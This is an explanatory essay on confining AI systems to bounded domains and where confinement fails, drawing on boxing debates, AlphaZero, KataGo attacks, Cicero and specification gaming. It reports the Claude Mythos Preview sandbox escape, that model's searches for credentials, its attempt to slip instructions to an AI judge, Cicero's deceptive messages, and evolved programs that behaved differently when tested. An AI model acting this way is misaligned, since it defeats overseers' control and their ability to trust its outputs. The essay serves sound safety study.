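# Confining strategic AI systems to bounded domains, and the limits of containment

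## What it means to confine an AI system to one domain

AI containment, also known as boxing or confinement, means keeping an AI system from affecting anything outside its assigned task, except through outputs its operators have approved. Computer scientists and philosophers have discussed it mainly as a precaution for systems whose goals no one can confirm are safe. If such a system can only play a game or answer questions, its goals may matter less. The entry on boxing at LessWrong, an online forum that has hosted much of this discussion, describes isolating a powerful AI from the world "save for limited communication with its human liaison". The entry's contributors doubt that such a box would contain a very capable system in the long run.

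A chess engine that beats every human player cannot send an email, but a language model with internet access can, even if it plays chess far worse. We can't tell from playing strength which of the two could cause trouble outside the game, though people often speak as if a system's danger depended on its skill. The question is whether people can confine a system that plans better than they do to a narrow task, and what their success would depend on.

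In April 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, disclosed that its model Claude Mythos Preview had got out of a restricted test environment and onto the internet. The *Claude Mythos Preview system card*, the company's published safety report on the model, says in a footnote that the researcher found out through an unexpected email from the model. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026) reports that the testers had told the model to attempt the escape, but nobody had told it to post information about its actions online, which it also did. According to another footnote in the system card, the computer that the model escaped from was separate from the system that ran the model and stored its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and in this test the model showed no ability to reach those weights or any of Anthropic's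 internal systems. Whether the model "escaped" therefore depends on whether one means leaving the test environment or gaining access to the system that ran it.

### The terms

A *bounded domain* is a task with a fixed set of allowed inputs, actions and outcomes, such as a board game or a test environment. *Strategic competence* is the ability to choose actions by working out their later consequences, including how others will respond. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Nick Bostrom (2012) uses "intelligence" to mean something close to this, "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He adds that an agent could be superintelligent without reasoning equally well in every domain. Confining a system to one domain would be much less promising if a superintelligent agent had to reason equally well in all of them.

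The *referee* is the software or person that enforces the task's rules and scores the result. In a computer chess match, it may be a short program that rejects illegal moves. For a coding assistant, it may be a set of automated tests or a second AI model that accepts or rejects the work. The *operator* is the person who runs the confined system and reads its output.

A *channel* is any way in which what happens inside the domain can affect what happens outside it. A chess move on a screen is a channel, and so is the final score. In computer security, channels that were never meant to carry information, such as how long a program takes to run, are called *covert channels*. A *sandbox* is an isolated software environment that limits which files, programs and networks a system can reach. It narrows the channels but never closes all of them, since a system with no outputs would be useless. According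 to *Superintelligence 13*, a chapter summary written for an online reading group, Bostrom concedes in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that the AI has to interact with the world to be useful and that small interactions are hard to eliminate. The builders of a sandbox therefore have to decide how much can pass through the channels they leave open.

### Skill, knowledge, a route and a reason

We need to distinguish between an AI system's skill at its task, its knowledge of the world outside that task, any physical or software route it has to that world, and any reason it has to use that route.

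Tournaments and benchmarks measure a system's skill, which does not by itself enable the system to affect anything outside its task. Skill is also separate from knowledge of the outside world. A chess engine takes in board positions, which contain no information about the computer it runs on or the person watching. A language model trained on web text starts with much more of this knowledge, because the text describes computers, networks and the companies that build AI. A route out is anything that could carry an effect across the boundary, such as a network connection, a bug in the sandbox or a reader who acts on the system's advice. A system has a reason to use a route, in the sense meant here, when its goals or training favour doing so over staying inside. Having such a reason does not imply that the system has feelings or experience.

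Each of these can occur without the others. A mail server can reach most of the internet but doesn't plan how to use that access. A language model without tools may contain detailed knowledge of how email works, but its output can affect the world only through the person who reads it. In the Mythos test, the testers supplied the reason to escape by asking the model to do it. The incident is therefore good evidence about the model's skill and the sandbox, but fairly weak evidence about whether the model would have looked for a way out unasked.

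Anthropic ran automated monitoring over its employees' work with the model and found attempts to circumvent restrictions in less than 0.01% of the model's responses, mostly from earlier versions. The attempts were most common where the model lacked access that its task required, or where a bug or an outage blocked it. When its sandbox was too restrictive for the job, it sometimes tried to launch a second job with looser permissions. When it lacked credentials for Slack or GitHub, it sometimes searched for some. The company is "fairly confident" that even the worst incidents were attempts to finish a user's task by unwanted means, with no hidden goal behind them. Anthropic has an interest in that interpretation, and a system that hid a goal well would leave few traces. Still, the attempts clustered around blocked tasks, as one would expect if the model crossed boundaries in order to complete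 its task.

In a February 2025 essay on when AI systems would seek power against their developers' intentions, Joe Carlsmith gives a similar set of conditions. The system's behaviour must come from a planning process, its model of the world must be good enough to reveal the paths to power, it must care about consequences over a long enough period, and going rogue must be the better choice overall given its options. He treats each condition as a place where developers can intervene. The condition about time is easy to overlook. A system with ten minutes to finish a coding task, for example, might do better with a large amount of stolen computing power but have no time to steal it. Carlsmith thinks that existing AI agents already meet many of the conditions on planning and motivation, but that people could probably get a large amount of useful intellectual work out of systems that don't meet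 them.

### How a narrow goal can reach outside its domain

The obvious safeguard, giving a system a goal that lies wholly inside its domain, may not remove its reason to act outside it. Bostrom's 2012 paper contains the standard argument for this. It concerns *instrumental incentives*, which are reasons to bring something about because it helps achieve another goal. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain intermediate aims would make success more likely for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His candidates include self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources.

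In two of his examples, a goal looks safely bounded but does not limit the means used to pursue it. In one, a superintelligence cares only about what happens within a small volume of space. It would still have reason to gather resources from far outside that volume, both to defend it and to build computers that work out better uses for it. In the other, an agent has the goal of making exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it can use more resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they meet the specification. Each check adds less than the one before, but the agent keeps checking as long as no other action has a higher expected value.

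Much depends on costs, however. Bostrom attaches the condition that acquiring resources must carry no relevant cost for the paperclip agent, and he grants that agents without cheap means of expansion may find it not worth the investment. Carlsmith makes the comparison explicit. He sets the best rogue option against the best permitted one, and asks how likely the rogue option is to succeed, how much the system values success, how much it dislikes failure, and how averse it is to the steps along the way. Roughly, in symbols, going rogue pays when

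p·A − (1 − p)·F − I > S

where p is the chance of success, A the value of success, F the cost of failure, I the system's aversion to the steps themselves, and S the value of the best permitted option.

In a hypothetical example, a game-playing system wins 99% of its games by legal play, and a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, so S is 0.99. Suppose it could also tamper with the referee, which would secure the win 99.5% of the time, and that a failed attempt only loses the game. Tampering then has the higher expected value, 0.995 against 0.99, even though the system already wins almost every game legally. If a failed attempt carries a further penalty worth more than one win, legal play has the higher expected value again. A very small advantage is therefore enough to favor tampering when there is no further penalty, and a moderate penalty can reverse this, provided that the referee detects the attempt.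 A system that doesn't represent the referee as something it could tamper with never makes the comparison.

Philosophers disagree about how far the general thesis holds. Dmitri Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* uses decision theory and finds that an agent whose desires are picked at random would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance and towards preserving its present desires. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, concludes that there is "at least an element of truth" in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but that the claim may predict little because an agent's options cannot always be ranked. The dispute matters a great deal for forecasting what unknown future systems will do, but less for confinement, because the designer usually knows what the system is rewarded for and can ask directly whether anything outside the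 domain would raise that reward.

### Limiting what a system can do, or shaping what it wants

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom divides methods for controlling an advanced AI into *capability control*, which limits what the system can do, and *motivation selection*, which shapes its goals.

Boxing is a form of capability control. So are "stunting", which limits the system's abilities or information, and "tripwires", which are tests run without the system's knowledge that shut it down if it crosses some line. *Superintelligence 13* notes a weakness in stunting, which is that a strong AI may infer a great deal from very little information. Motivation selection includes what Bostrom calls domesticity, giving the system goals that limit the range of things it would interfere with. *Superintelligence 14* gives oracles (systems that may only answer questions) as an example of domesticity, and suggests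 combining it with a physical box, so that the AI is trapped and also does not want to leave. One participant in the reading group was surprised that Bostrom considered domesticity easier to achieve than writing human values directly into a system, given his warnings about agents with modest paperclip goals. The objection is fair, because a goal that mentions only the domain does not limit interference outside it, and somebody would have to specify that limit as well.

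The line between limiting what a system can do and shaping its motives is not sharp. Bostrom classes "incentive methods" as capability control, yet they leave the system's abilities unchanged and use rewards and punishments to make cooperation serve its existing goals. Carlsmith speaks of "option control" and "motivation control", and complains that discussion of AI safety has focused on two extremes, systems that anyone could trust with any amount of power and boxes that would hold against the worst possible motives. Societies usually combine the two approaches, for example by making theft difficult and also teaching children that it is wrong.

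Some critics think the worry about boxes is overdone. Brian Clegg, in a review of *Superintelligence* quoted in the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 13*, thought Bostrom had given too little attention to pulling the plug, if necessary by shutting down the power station. Switching a system off stops it only if the operator learns of the problem in time, and the researcher in the Mythos test learned of the escape from its result. The summary also raises a different doubt, that a box may merely stall a dangerous system until somebody less careful builds another without one. Its author then wonders whether this is too pessimistic, since a well-contained system might be nearly as useful as a trustworthy one, or at least help people reach a more stable position.

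### Three routes out, and five questions

Effects get past the boundary of a domain by three main routes.

A flaw in the referee or the simulator can let a system obtain a score it did not earn by the intended means, without leaving its domain. This can still do harm because the score is an approved output. Operators act on it, and in training it determines which behaviour becomes more common. Anthropic's monitoring found fewer than ten instances in which an earlier version of Mythos Preview tried to sway an AI judge that kept rejecting its code. The judge's objections were partly valid and partly caused by a software error, and the model tried to slip instructions to the judge into its submission. Anthropic thinks the trick was very unlikely to fool most language models.

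Another route is an opening in the hardware or software, such as an unpatched bug, a stray password or a covert channel. Better engineering can close any such opening once somebody has found it. The remaining route is through the people who read the output, where engineering helps less because the system exists to produce output for them to read. The LessWrong entry lists two challenges for any box: preventing the AI from interacting with the world and preventing it from persuading someone to let it out. A corrupted referee falls under neither, and it is the easiest of the three routes to miss because it looks like success from outside.

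To find out what a given confinement rests on, one can ask five questions:

1. **What is the domain?** The answer should list the allowed inputs, actions and outcomes as the software enforces them, which may differ from the rules as people describe them.
2. **What crosses its boundary?** This covers approved outputs, scores, network traffic, side effects such as timing, and whatever the operators do after reading the results.
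3. **What does the system know of the outside?** That includes what it learned in training and what it could infer from its inputs.
4. **What is it rewarded for?** If anything outside the domain could raise the reward, there is an instrumental incentive to reach it.
5. **Which assumption carries the safety?** This is the assumption whose failure would let the system out even if everything else worked as planned. For a chess engine it may be that nothing beyond the board figures in its calculations at all; for an agent in a sandbox, that the sandbox has no exploitable bug. A developer can check the first by reading the program, while the second stands only until somebody, or some system, finds the bug.

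## Chess, Go and Diplomacy programs: strategy inside a game

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, introduced the game-playing program AlphaZero in 2017. It learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself, without using human games, and soon beat the strongest existing program in each. DeepMind published the design in detail, so anyone can check whether the program's calculations include anything beyond the board.

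### How AlphaZero chooses a move

The input is a board position. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the chess input as 119 grids, each eight squares by eight. Most mark where the pieces of each type stand, now and at the seven previous steps. A few record what the board alone doesn't show, such as whose turn it is and who may still castle. The Go input has 17 grids.

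The program chooses each move from a fixed list. The list for Go has 362 entries, one for each of the 361 points where a player can place a stone and one for passing. The list for chess has 4,672, one for each combination of 64 starting squares and 73 ways of moving. Most of these are illegal in any given position, so the program sets their probability to zero and rescales the rest.

A neural network connects the two. For a position s it computes

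(p, v) = f(s)

where p gives a probability to every move on the list and v, a number between −1 and 1, estimates how the game will end. On its own the network plays by something like instinct. AlphaZero adds a look-ahead procedure, *Monte Carlo tree search*, which plays out many short lines from the current position. At each step it favours moves that the network rates highly, that have led to good positions so far, and that it has not yet tried often. When a line reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the result goes into the running average of every move that led there. In training, AlphaZero ran 800 of these simulations before each move. The share of simulations that pass through a move becomes its new probability, π. If 600 of the 800 began with the same move, for instance, π for that move is 0.75.

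Training starts from a network with random parameters, which plays both sides of every game. At the end, the rules give a result z of −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw or 1 for a win. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters θ to reduce

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term measures the network's error in predicting the game's result, and the second measures how far its move probabilities differ from those the search produced. The last term keeps the parameters small. The search usually finds better moves than the network alone, so training the network to imitate the search improves it, and a better network then improves the next search. The chess version trained on 44 million games in about nine hours, using thousands of specialised chips.

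Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) report in *AlphaZero* that, in the final evaluation, the program won 155 of 1,000 chess games against Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion, lost 6 and drew the rest. AlphaZero also won 91.2% of its shogi games against the program Elmo and 61% of its Go games against its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero. In chess, it examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million. Silver, Hubert and colleagues add in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* that AlphaZero still beat Stockfish with a tenth of its opponent's thinking time.

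AlphaZero's results against Stockfish are now out of date. Its score corresponds to a lead of roughly 50 Elo points, the usual measure of playing strength. According to its release notes, Stockfish 11 was already 150 points stronger than the version that lost. The project has since replaced its handwritten rules for judging positions with a neural network, and Stockfish 19, released in 2026, is up to 44 points stronger than the previous version.

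People can no longer compete with the best Go programs on even terms, according to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026). Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat the program KataGo two games to one in July 2026. But he began with a two-stone handicap in his favour, according to the Hong Kong newspaper 信報's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), and in the deciding game he had five hours to think while KataGo had 20 seconds a move.

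### Would more training lead it out of the game?

Suppose DeepMind had left AlphaZero training on Go for a thousand years. More computing power would make it play better, so by Bostrom's argument one might expect it to start looking for more computers once it became skilled enough. The case against this rests on three facts about the program's design.

AlphaZero's model of the world contains only game positions. To look ahead, it applies the rules of the game, which programmers supplied, to one position and gets another. A plan to take over a data centre would involve states of the world that this procedure cannot generate, so the search never evaluates such a plan, however long it runs.

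Whatever happens inside its network, a Go program can output only one of 362 moves, and the game software does nothing with that move except update the board.

Nothing outside the board changes the program's training signal. The result z depends on the final position and the scoring rules. Training strengthens what has led to wins, and in this setting only moves have done so. If the program acquired a second computer, it would receive no credit unless it then won more games, and no sequence of moves in self-play can acquire one. Hardware speed doesn't affect the signal either, because the search in training stops after 800 simulations, however long they take.

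If all three hold, further training improves only AlphaZero's judgement of positions. I find no gap in that argument as applied to the published design, and it does not depend on how strong the program becomes.

The programs' moves do affect people. Dean (2026), in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, recalls the 2016 match in which AlphaGo, DeepMind's predecessor to AlphaZero, beat the champion Lee Sedol. The engineers estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human player would choose AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game. Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply and later called the program creative. But AlphaZero learned by playing itself, so surprising a person never helped it win during training.

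A small change to the training would alter that, such as having the program learn from online games against people and recording a win whenever the opponent resigned or ran out of time. Its inputs and outputs would stay the same, but training would favour any style of play that tired or discouraged people. The program could become good at this without containing anything we would recognise as a concept of a person. The premise about the training signal is therefore probably the easiest of the three to break without noticing.

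A more common objection is that the program running the game may have bugs, and that a sufficiently thorough learner might stumble on a bizarre sequence of legal moves that triggers one and get out of the game that way.

Moves that triggered bugs in the game software would probably crash it long before they produced a useful exploit. Most bugs stop a program or scramble its data, and a crashed game has no final position to score, so the training procedure has nothing to reinforce. The engineers get an error message and fix the bug. To escape, the program would have to make moves that corrupted the computer's memory so precisely that the computer ran instructions affecting something outside the game, and it would get no reward for partial progress. If the exploit needed ten particular moves in a row, each from about 250 legal ones, and good play didn't favor them, random choice would find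 the sequence about once in 10²⁴ attempts. AlphaZero's 2017 training in Go took 21 million games. Even if the program did break out, training would not reinforce the moves responsible unless they also helped it win.

This reply works less well for an ordinary error in the code for the rules. If that code wrongly counted some position as a win, AlphaZero's search would use the same code, find the position and play towards it. Other learning programs have exploited such errors many times.

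### Widening the task, and joining narrow systems together

The argument covers board games, which few people worry about. It is unclear how much broader a task can become before a system loses this focus.

In 2018 researchers wanted to use AlphaZero's methods outside games. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018), the computer scientist Pedro Domingos calls games "a very, very unusual thing". Games have a goal that a program can score exactly and, as the robotics researcher Chelsea Finn points out in the same article, a perfect simulator. Much the same properties keep AlphaZero inside its game. Domingos contrasts games with Tay, a Twitter chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016 with the objective of engaging people. Tay produced racist insults because they engaged people best, and Microsoft withdrew it in less than a day. Its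 score depended on how people reacted, so its training involved the world outside the program from the start.

The size of a task seems to matter little. Shogi has 11,259 encoded moves, more than twice as many as chess, but a shogi program has no more access to the outside world than a chess program. A change matters if it breaks one of the premises. A program that learns how its environment responds, instead of using rules written by programmers, may come to represent whatever its data contain. Data made up of Go positions would still limit it to Go, but footage from a camera pointed at the playing hall would also show it the opponent and the power cable. Adding "request more search time" to the list of moves would give a Go program its first incentive to seek computing power and a way to request it. A language model that plays chess by typing commands on a computer has lost all three protections,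 and some models in this setup have altered the game's files instead of playing on.

Nobody has measured how far these changes can go before a system loses its focus. I doubt there is a single threshold, because the changes differ in kind and a designer can make any of them without the others.

The other question is how general a system could be if each of its parts did only a narrow task. AlphaZero is a modest example. Its learning procedure is general, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and a network trained for chess cannot play Go well, as *Learning to Play* (2026) notes. A short program could recognise the board and call the right one of the three networks. The combined system would play all three games at a superhuman level, and the argument above would apply to it unchanged.

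Eric Drexler developed this idea on a much larger scale in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He argued that advanced AI could be a growing collection of systems that each perform a bounded task, such as translating a text or designing a component, rather than one agent with its own long-term goals. He called this comprehensive AI services. Some services would develop new ones, so the collection as a whole could learn to do nearly anything. Drexler separates the process that produces a system from the system it produces. On this view, AI could speed up AI research enormously without any program that rewrites itself in pursuit of a goal.

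This approach has much in its favor, because engineers can give each service only the information and time its task requires. They can also inspect what passes between services, which they cannot easily do with the internal workings of one large network. But the premises have to hold for the assembled system as well as for its parts. A service that drafts plans, another that writes code and a third that runs it may each be as narrow as a chess engine, but together they can pursue an objective through the outside world if somebody connects them in a loop. Drexler anticipated part of this problem and argued that designers could prevent collusion between services, for example by giving them different knowledge and purposes.

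Commercial incentives are another problem. Customers pay for systems that complete long, varied jobs without supervision, and developers have mostly met that demand with general-purpose language models. Drexler may still be right that highly capable AI could take the form of services, but this is a reason to doubt that it will unless developers deliberately choose that form.

### Gaps in a superhuman Go player

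Anyone who builds a larger system from narrow parts also relies on each part to do its task well in every situation, including those its developers never tried. KataGo, the program Shin played, is strong evidence that superhuman average performance does not guarantee this. It learned by self-play in much the same way as AlphaZero.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. These attackers could place stones or pass, like any player, and their developers could query KataGo's network but not see its parameters. The first attacker was trained with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without look-ahead search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early. The attacker then passed too, which ended the game, and the computer scoring rules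 gave KataGo no points for a large area because a few of the attacker's stones were still in it.

Wang and colleagues blocked the trick by forbidding KataGo to pass while passing could still affect the result. The first attacker then lost all 1,000 of its games, so they trained another, which found a different weakness. It got KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of such a game, often until one move before the capture. This *cyclic attack* beat the undefended program in 97.3% of games when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move, which makes it much stronger than any human. When KataGo ran ten million simulations per move, which takes over an hour on good consumer hardware, the attack still won 72% of a 50-game sample.

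The attackers are bad at Go and lose to human amateurs. People can also learn the attack. According to the project's page *Human games*, Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied the game records and then beat a top KataGo bot on a public server in 14 of 15 games without computer help.

KataGo's developer responded by adding examples of cyclic positions to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested that defence and two others. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo against it. The table gives the attackers' results against this defence and the developer's. Its first row comes from Wang and colleagues, and the 4% comes from the project page *Iterated adversarial training*.

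| Defence | New attack | Simulations per move by the defender | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic examples in training, May 2023 version | Retrained cyclic attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| Same, December 2023 version | "Gift" attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Same, December 2023 version | Retrained cyclic attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Same, May 2024 version | Cyclic attack with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
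| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Attacker from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained cyclic attack | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | The same attack | 4,096 | 4% |

The remaining defence was a new Go program built on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the old type had caused the vulnerability. According to Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?*, it lost 78% of its games to a new attack.

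The defences made KataGo nearly immune to each attack it had trained against, and extra search sometimes helped a great deal, as the drop from 81% to 4% indicates. But KataGo did not learn the general idea of a vulnerable ring, which a novice can pick up in a few minutes. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program whose only opponent shares its blind spots gets little practice at anything that would expose them. David Wu, who created KataGo, told Scientific American that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

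This evidence gives reasons for both confidence and doubt about confinement. Millions of games of self-play did not uncover a simple winning trick that was within the rules and would have earned the full reward, so it is harder to believe that the same process would stumble on an exploit in the operating system. But a search aimed at the weakness found it with a small fraction of KataGo's training budget. A way out may therefore exist even if a system never stepped outside its task in training, and a superhuman program used to guard another system might have blind spots that the other system could learn to use.

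### Cicero, whose moves include messages

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players each command a European power in the years before the First World War. They negotiate in private, write their orders in secret and reveal them all at once. Players are free to break their promises. The game is bounded, with a fixed map, a fixed set of legal orders and an exact score. But a player who can't win other players' cooperation rarely does well, so a Diplomacy program needs to negotiate.

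*Human-Level Play in the Game of Diplomacy by Combining Language Models with Strategic Reasoning* (Bakhtin et al., 2022) describes Cicero, a program Meta built to play Diplomacy. A planning module uses the board and the conversations so far to predict what each player will do. It then chooses Cicero's orders, as well as the orders Cicero will encourage the player it is messaging to make. A language model trained on messages from about 40,000 online games writes a message that fits both sets of orders, and filters discard messages that contradict the state of the game or look like strategic blunders. The planner stays close to the way people play, because a program that learns only from games against itself may settle on conventions that human allies don't share.

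Cicero played 40 games anonymously in an online league between August and October 2022, facing 82 people and sending 5,277 messages. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents. An equal split among the seven players in a game would give each about 14%. Cicero ranked in the top tenth of participants who had played more than one game.

Meta's team described Cicero as largely honest and helpful to the people it spoke with. *AI Deception* (2023) disputes this, claiming that Cicero "engages in premeditated deception" and breaks its agreements. In one game Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to move against England in the North Sea, then promised to protect England there. In another it attacked Russia despite a non-aggression pact, and when the player asked why, it answered that it had expected Russia to attack first. Once, after a ten-minute outage, it explained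 its absence by saying it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

The two sides partly mean different things by honesty. Cicero was designed to base each message on the orders it was planning at the time, but it replanned as the game went on and could drop those orders regardless of what it had promised. It could therefore break a pact because its plan had changed, without any intention to deceive when it sent the message. The North Sea case is harder to explain as a change of plan, because Cicero made the two incompatible commitments so close together. The girlfriend message had nothing to do with the planner. It was most likely imitation, since Cicero's language model was trained on people's messages, and people who disappear for ten minutes tend to give a reason. A player who read the message still acquired a false belief about the world outside the game.

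Talking probably contributed less to Cicero's success than the program's reputation suggests. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran two dozen further games between Cicero and human players, totaling more than 200 player-hours, and coded the messages to compare what players said with what they did. Cicero consistently outplayed the humans because of its tactics, but it was weak at both deception and persuasion.

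Unlike AlphaZero, Cicero could affect the world outside its game through its messages to people, but it made fairly modest use of that ability. Of the three premises, the one about outputs fails completely, because a sentence in English can be about anything and the person who reads it can act anywhere. The premise about the model of the world fails partly, because the language model learned from things that real people wrote. Cicero was harmless mostly because its planner's goals concerned only the map and the stakes of an online board game were low. A more persuasive program that talked to the person in charge of its confinement would pose a greater risk.

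Language models can now play full games of Diplomacy without a specialised planner. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) presents software that lets any language model play, including exchanging messages with other players. Even fairly small models completed whole games, and larger ones generally did better. Some timed their betrayals well and planned far ahead without being trained for Diplomacy, and Kimi-K2 changed its behaviour markedly when it faced stronger opponents. The opponents were mainly two small language models, so these results provide little evidence of how well such systems would persuade people.

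## Programs that exploited flaws in the game, the simulator or the hardware

AlphaZero had few flaws to exploit, because the rules of chess and Go are short and programmers can write them out exactly. Most tasks have longer rules, rougher simulators or real hardware, and programs that search for a high score have often got one in ways nobody intended. Researchers call this *specification gaming*, or scoring well on a task as written while defeating its purpose. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) defines it as an action that scores highly on the evaluation function but that the developers or users did not intend. "Reward hacking" often means the same thing, though some writers keep that term for exploits that a system learns during training.

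### Eurisko's fleets

Traveller is a science-fiction wargame whose fleet tournament had more than a hundred pages of rules. Each player spent an imaginary trillion credits on a fleet of up to 100 ships, choosing about 50 features for each ship, such as armour, engines and weapons, and the fleets then fought. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, won the American national tournaments of 1981 and 1982 using fleets he had designed with the help of his program Eurisko. He had never played the game before the first tournament.

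Eurisko worked with *heuristics* (rules of thumb) and gave each a worth between 0 and 1,000 based on how useful it had been. Lenat typed in 146 concepts that described the game and supplied a sensible starting fleet. The program altered the fleet, simulated a battle between two versions, and compared the winner with the loser to form new design rules, which guided the next alterations. *EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) reports a total of 1,300 hours of computing, with each battle taking between 2 and 30 minutes. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984), which draws on an interview with Lenat, reports about 10,000 battles. The two accounts agree if the average battle took about eight minutes.

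The game's designers had concluded from their computer model that the best fleet had about 20 huge ships, and most players brought something similar. Eurisko's 1981 fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In a typical first exchange of fire it lost about 15 ships and sank 5, which left 81 against 15. It usually had more than 40 ships left when the enemy had none.

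One of Eurisko's 96 ships was so small and agile that ordinary weapons could not hit it. If the fleet was losing, this ship could keep fighting alone while the others withdrew for repairs, and the battle would in effect start again. Lenat explained this to his opponent in the final, who did a few calculations and surrendered. Eurisko also used a quirk in the rules for casualties. A hit on the crew cut its number to the next lower power of ten, such as from 82 to 10, so the program designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, which left enough crew after the first hit reduced the number to 100.

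The organisers changed the rules for 1982, with changes that included a ban on repairs. Eurisko then produced a fleet of fast ships with no armour and won again. According to Johnson, the organisers had announced the final rules only about a week beforehand, and afterwards asked Lenat not to come back.

Eurisko deserves only part of the credit for this. Lenat went through its results every morning, removed the rules he thought were wrong and rewarded the ones he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the 1981 win and Eurisko 40%, and said that neither could have won alone. By his account, the program came up with all the innovative designs. Outsiders could not check this for decades because Lenat did not release the code. White_Flame recounts in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that it turned up in an archive of old Stanford files in 2023, after Lenat's death. Another enthusiast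 has since run it almost unchanged. This shows that Eurisko was a working program, but the 60/40 split is still only Lenat's estimate.

Every fleet was legal, so no boundary failed in the tournaments themselves, but the rules allowed fleets that their writers had not had in mind. Whether this counts as specification gaming depends on whose purpose is the standard. The program served Lenat's purpose, which was to win, but the organisers had wanted a plausible naval contest. Lenat readily admitted that it had found "synergistic loopholes rather than genuine naval insights". He thought its lack of common sense had helped, because it had few preconceptions about what a good fleet looked like.

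Another episode in the same paper is less famous but more relevant to confinement. One of the first heuristics that Eurisko created soon reached a worth of 999, and Lenat could not at first see why. Whenever the program made a valuable discovery, the heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers, and so collected credit for other rules' work. Lenat found this hard to prevent, because Eurisko's rules could modify any part of the program, including the procedure that scored them and any safeguard he might add. He eventually set aside a small body of code that the rest of the system could not change.

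### Creatures that broke their simulators

An *evolutionary algorithm* uses less knowledge than Eurisko did. It copies a set of candidate designs with random changes, scores each with a *fitness function*, and breeds the next generation mostly from those that score best. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects researchers' first-hand accounts of running such algorithms, including many in which the highest-scoring designs were useless.

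Sometimes the simulator worked properly but the scoring rule was flawed. In 1994 Karl Sims evolved creatures made of simulated blocks and scored them on their average speed over the ground in ten simulated seconds. He hoped they would walk or slither, but he got tall, rigid towers that gained speed by falling over. Sims fixed this by letting each creature settle before the scoring began.

His simulator also had errors in its physics. Some swimming creatures twitched small body parts so quickly that calculation errors built up and pushed the creatures through the water at impossible speeds. Some jumpers knocked two corners of their bodies together, triggering a bug in the collision code that threw them into the air. In a later project, the simulator saved computing time by checking small creatures less often than large ones. The creatures evolved to have only a few cells, which reduced how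 often they were checked. Their lowest cells sank into the ground between checks and the simulator pushed them out again, which made the creatures vibrate rapidly across the floor.

Commercial software has such flaws too. A team at the University of Freiburg evolved a player for the Atari game Q\*bert. The player found a sequence of moves that made the game award points almost without limit, and raised the best published score from about 24,000 to nearly a million. Developers of the original game had never heard of the bug, though people had been playing the game for decades.

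Other candidates affected programs and files outside the simulation. In 1997 students at the University of Texas held a tournament for programs that played five-in-a-row on an unlimited board. One evolved program opened with a move extremely far away. Its opponents tried to enlarge their stored boards to include that point, ran out of memory and crashed. Unlike AlphaZero's training, the tournament counted an opponent's crash as a win.

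GenProg, an algorithm that evolves repairs for faulty software, produced a similar case. Researchers scored its candidate programs by comparing their output with correct answers stored in text files on the computer running the test. After several generations, many candidates suddenly received perfect scores. One candidate had deleted the answer files, and the test gave every program a perfect score when the files were missing. The deletion was probably an accident that selection had not encouraged, since it gave that candidate no advantage over the others.

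The case most relevant to testing AI systems comes from Charles Ofria, who wanted to stop self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. He measured each new mutant in a separate test environment and removed it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying speeds held steady for a while and then rose anyway, because the test always used the same inputs and the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received them. Ofria changed the inputs to match those of the normal environment. Some programs then performed the tasks that sped up their copying only part of the time, and one that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test. He succeeded when he began tracking copying speeds in the normal environment, along each line of descent.

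These programs had no concept of a test. Ofria's procedure removed every fast mutant that behaved the same way inside and outside the test, so the only fast mutants left were those that happened to behave differently. Hidden tests such as Bostrom's tripwires could also select for systems that behave differently when tested, if developers keep training a system against them.

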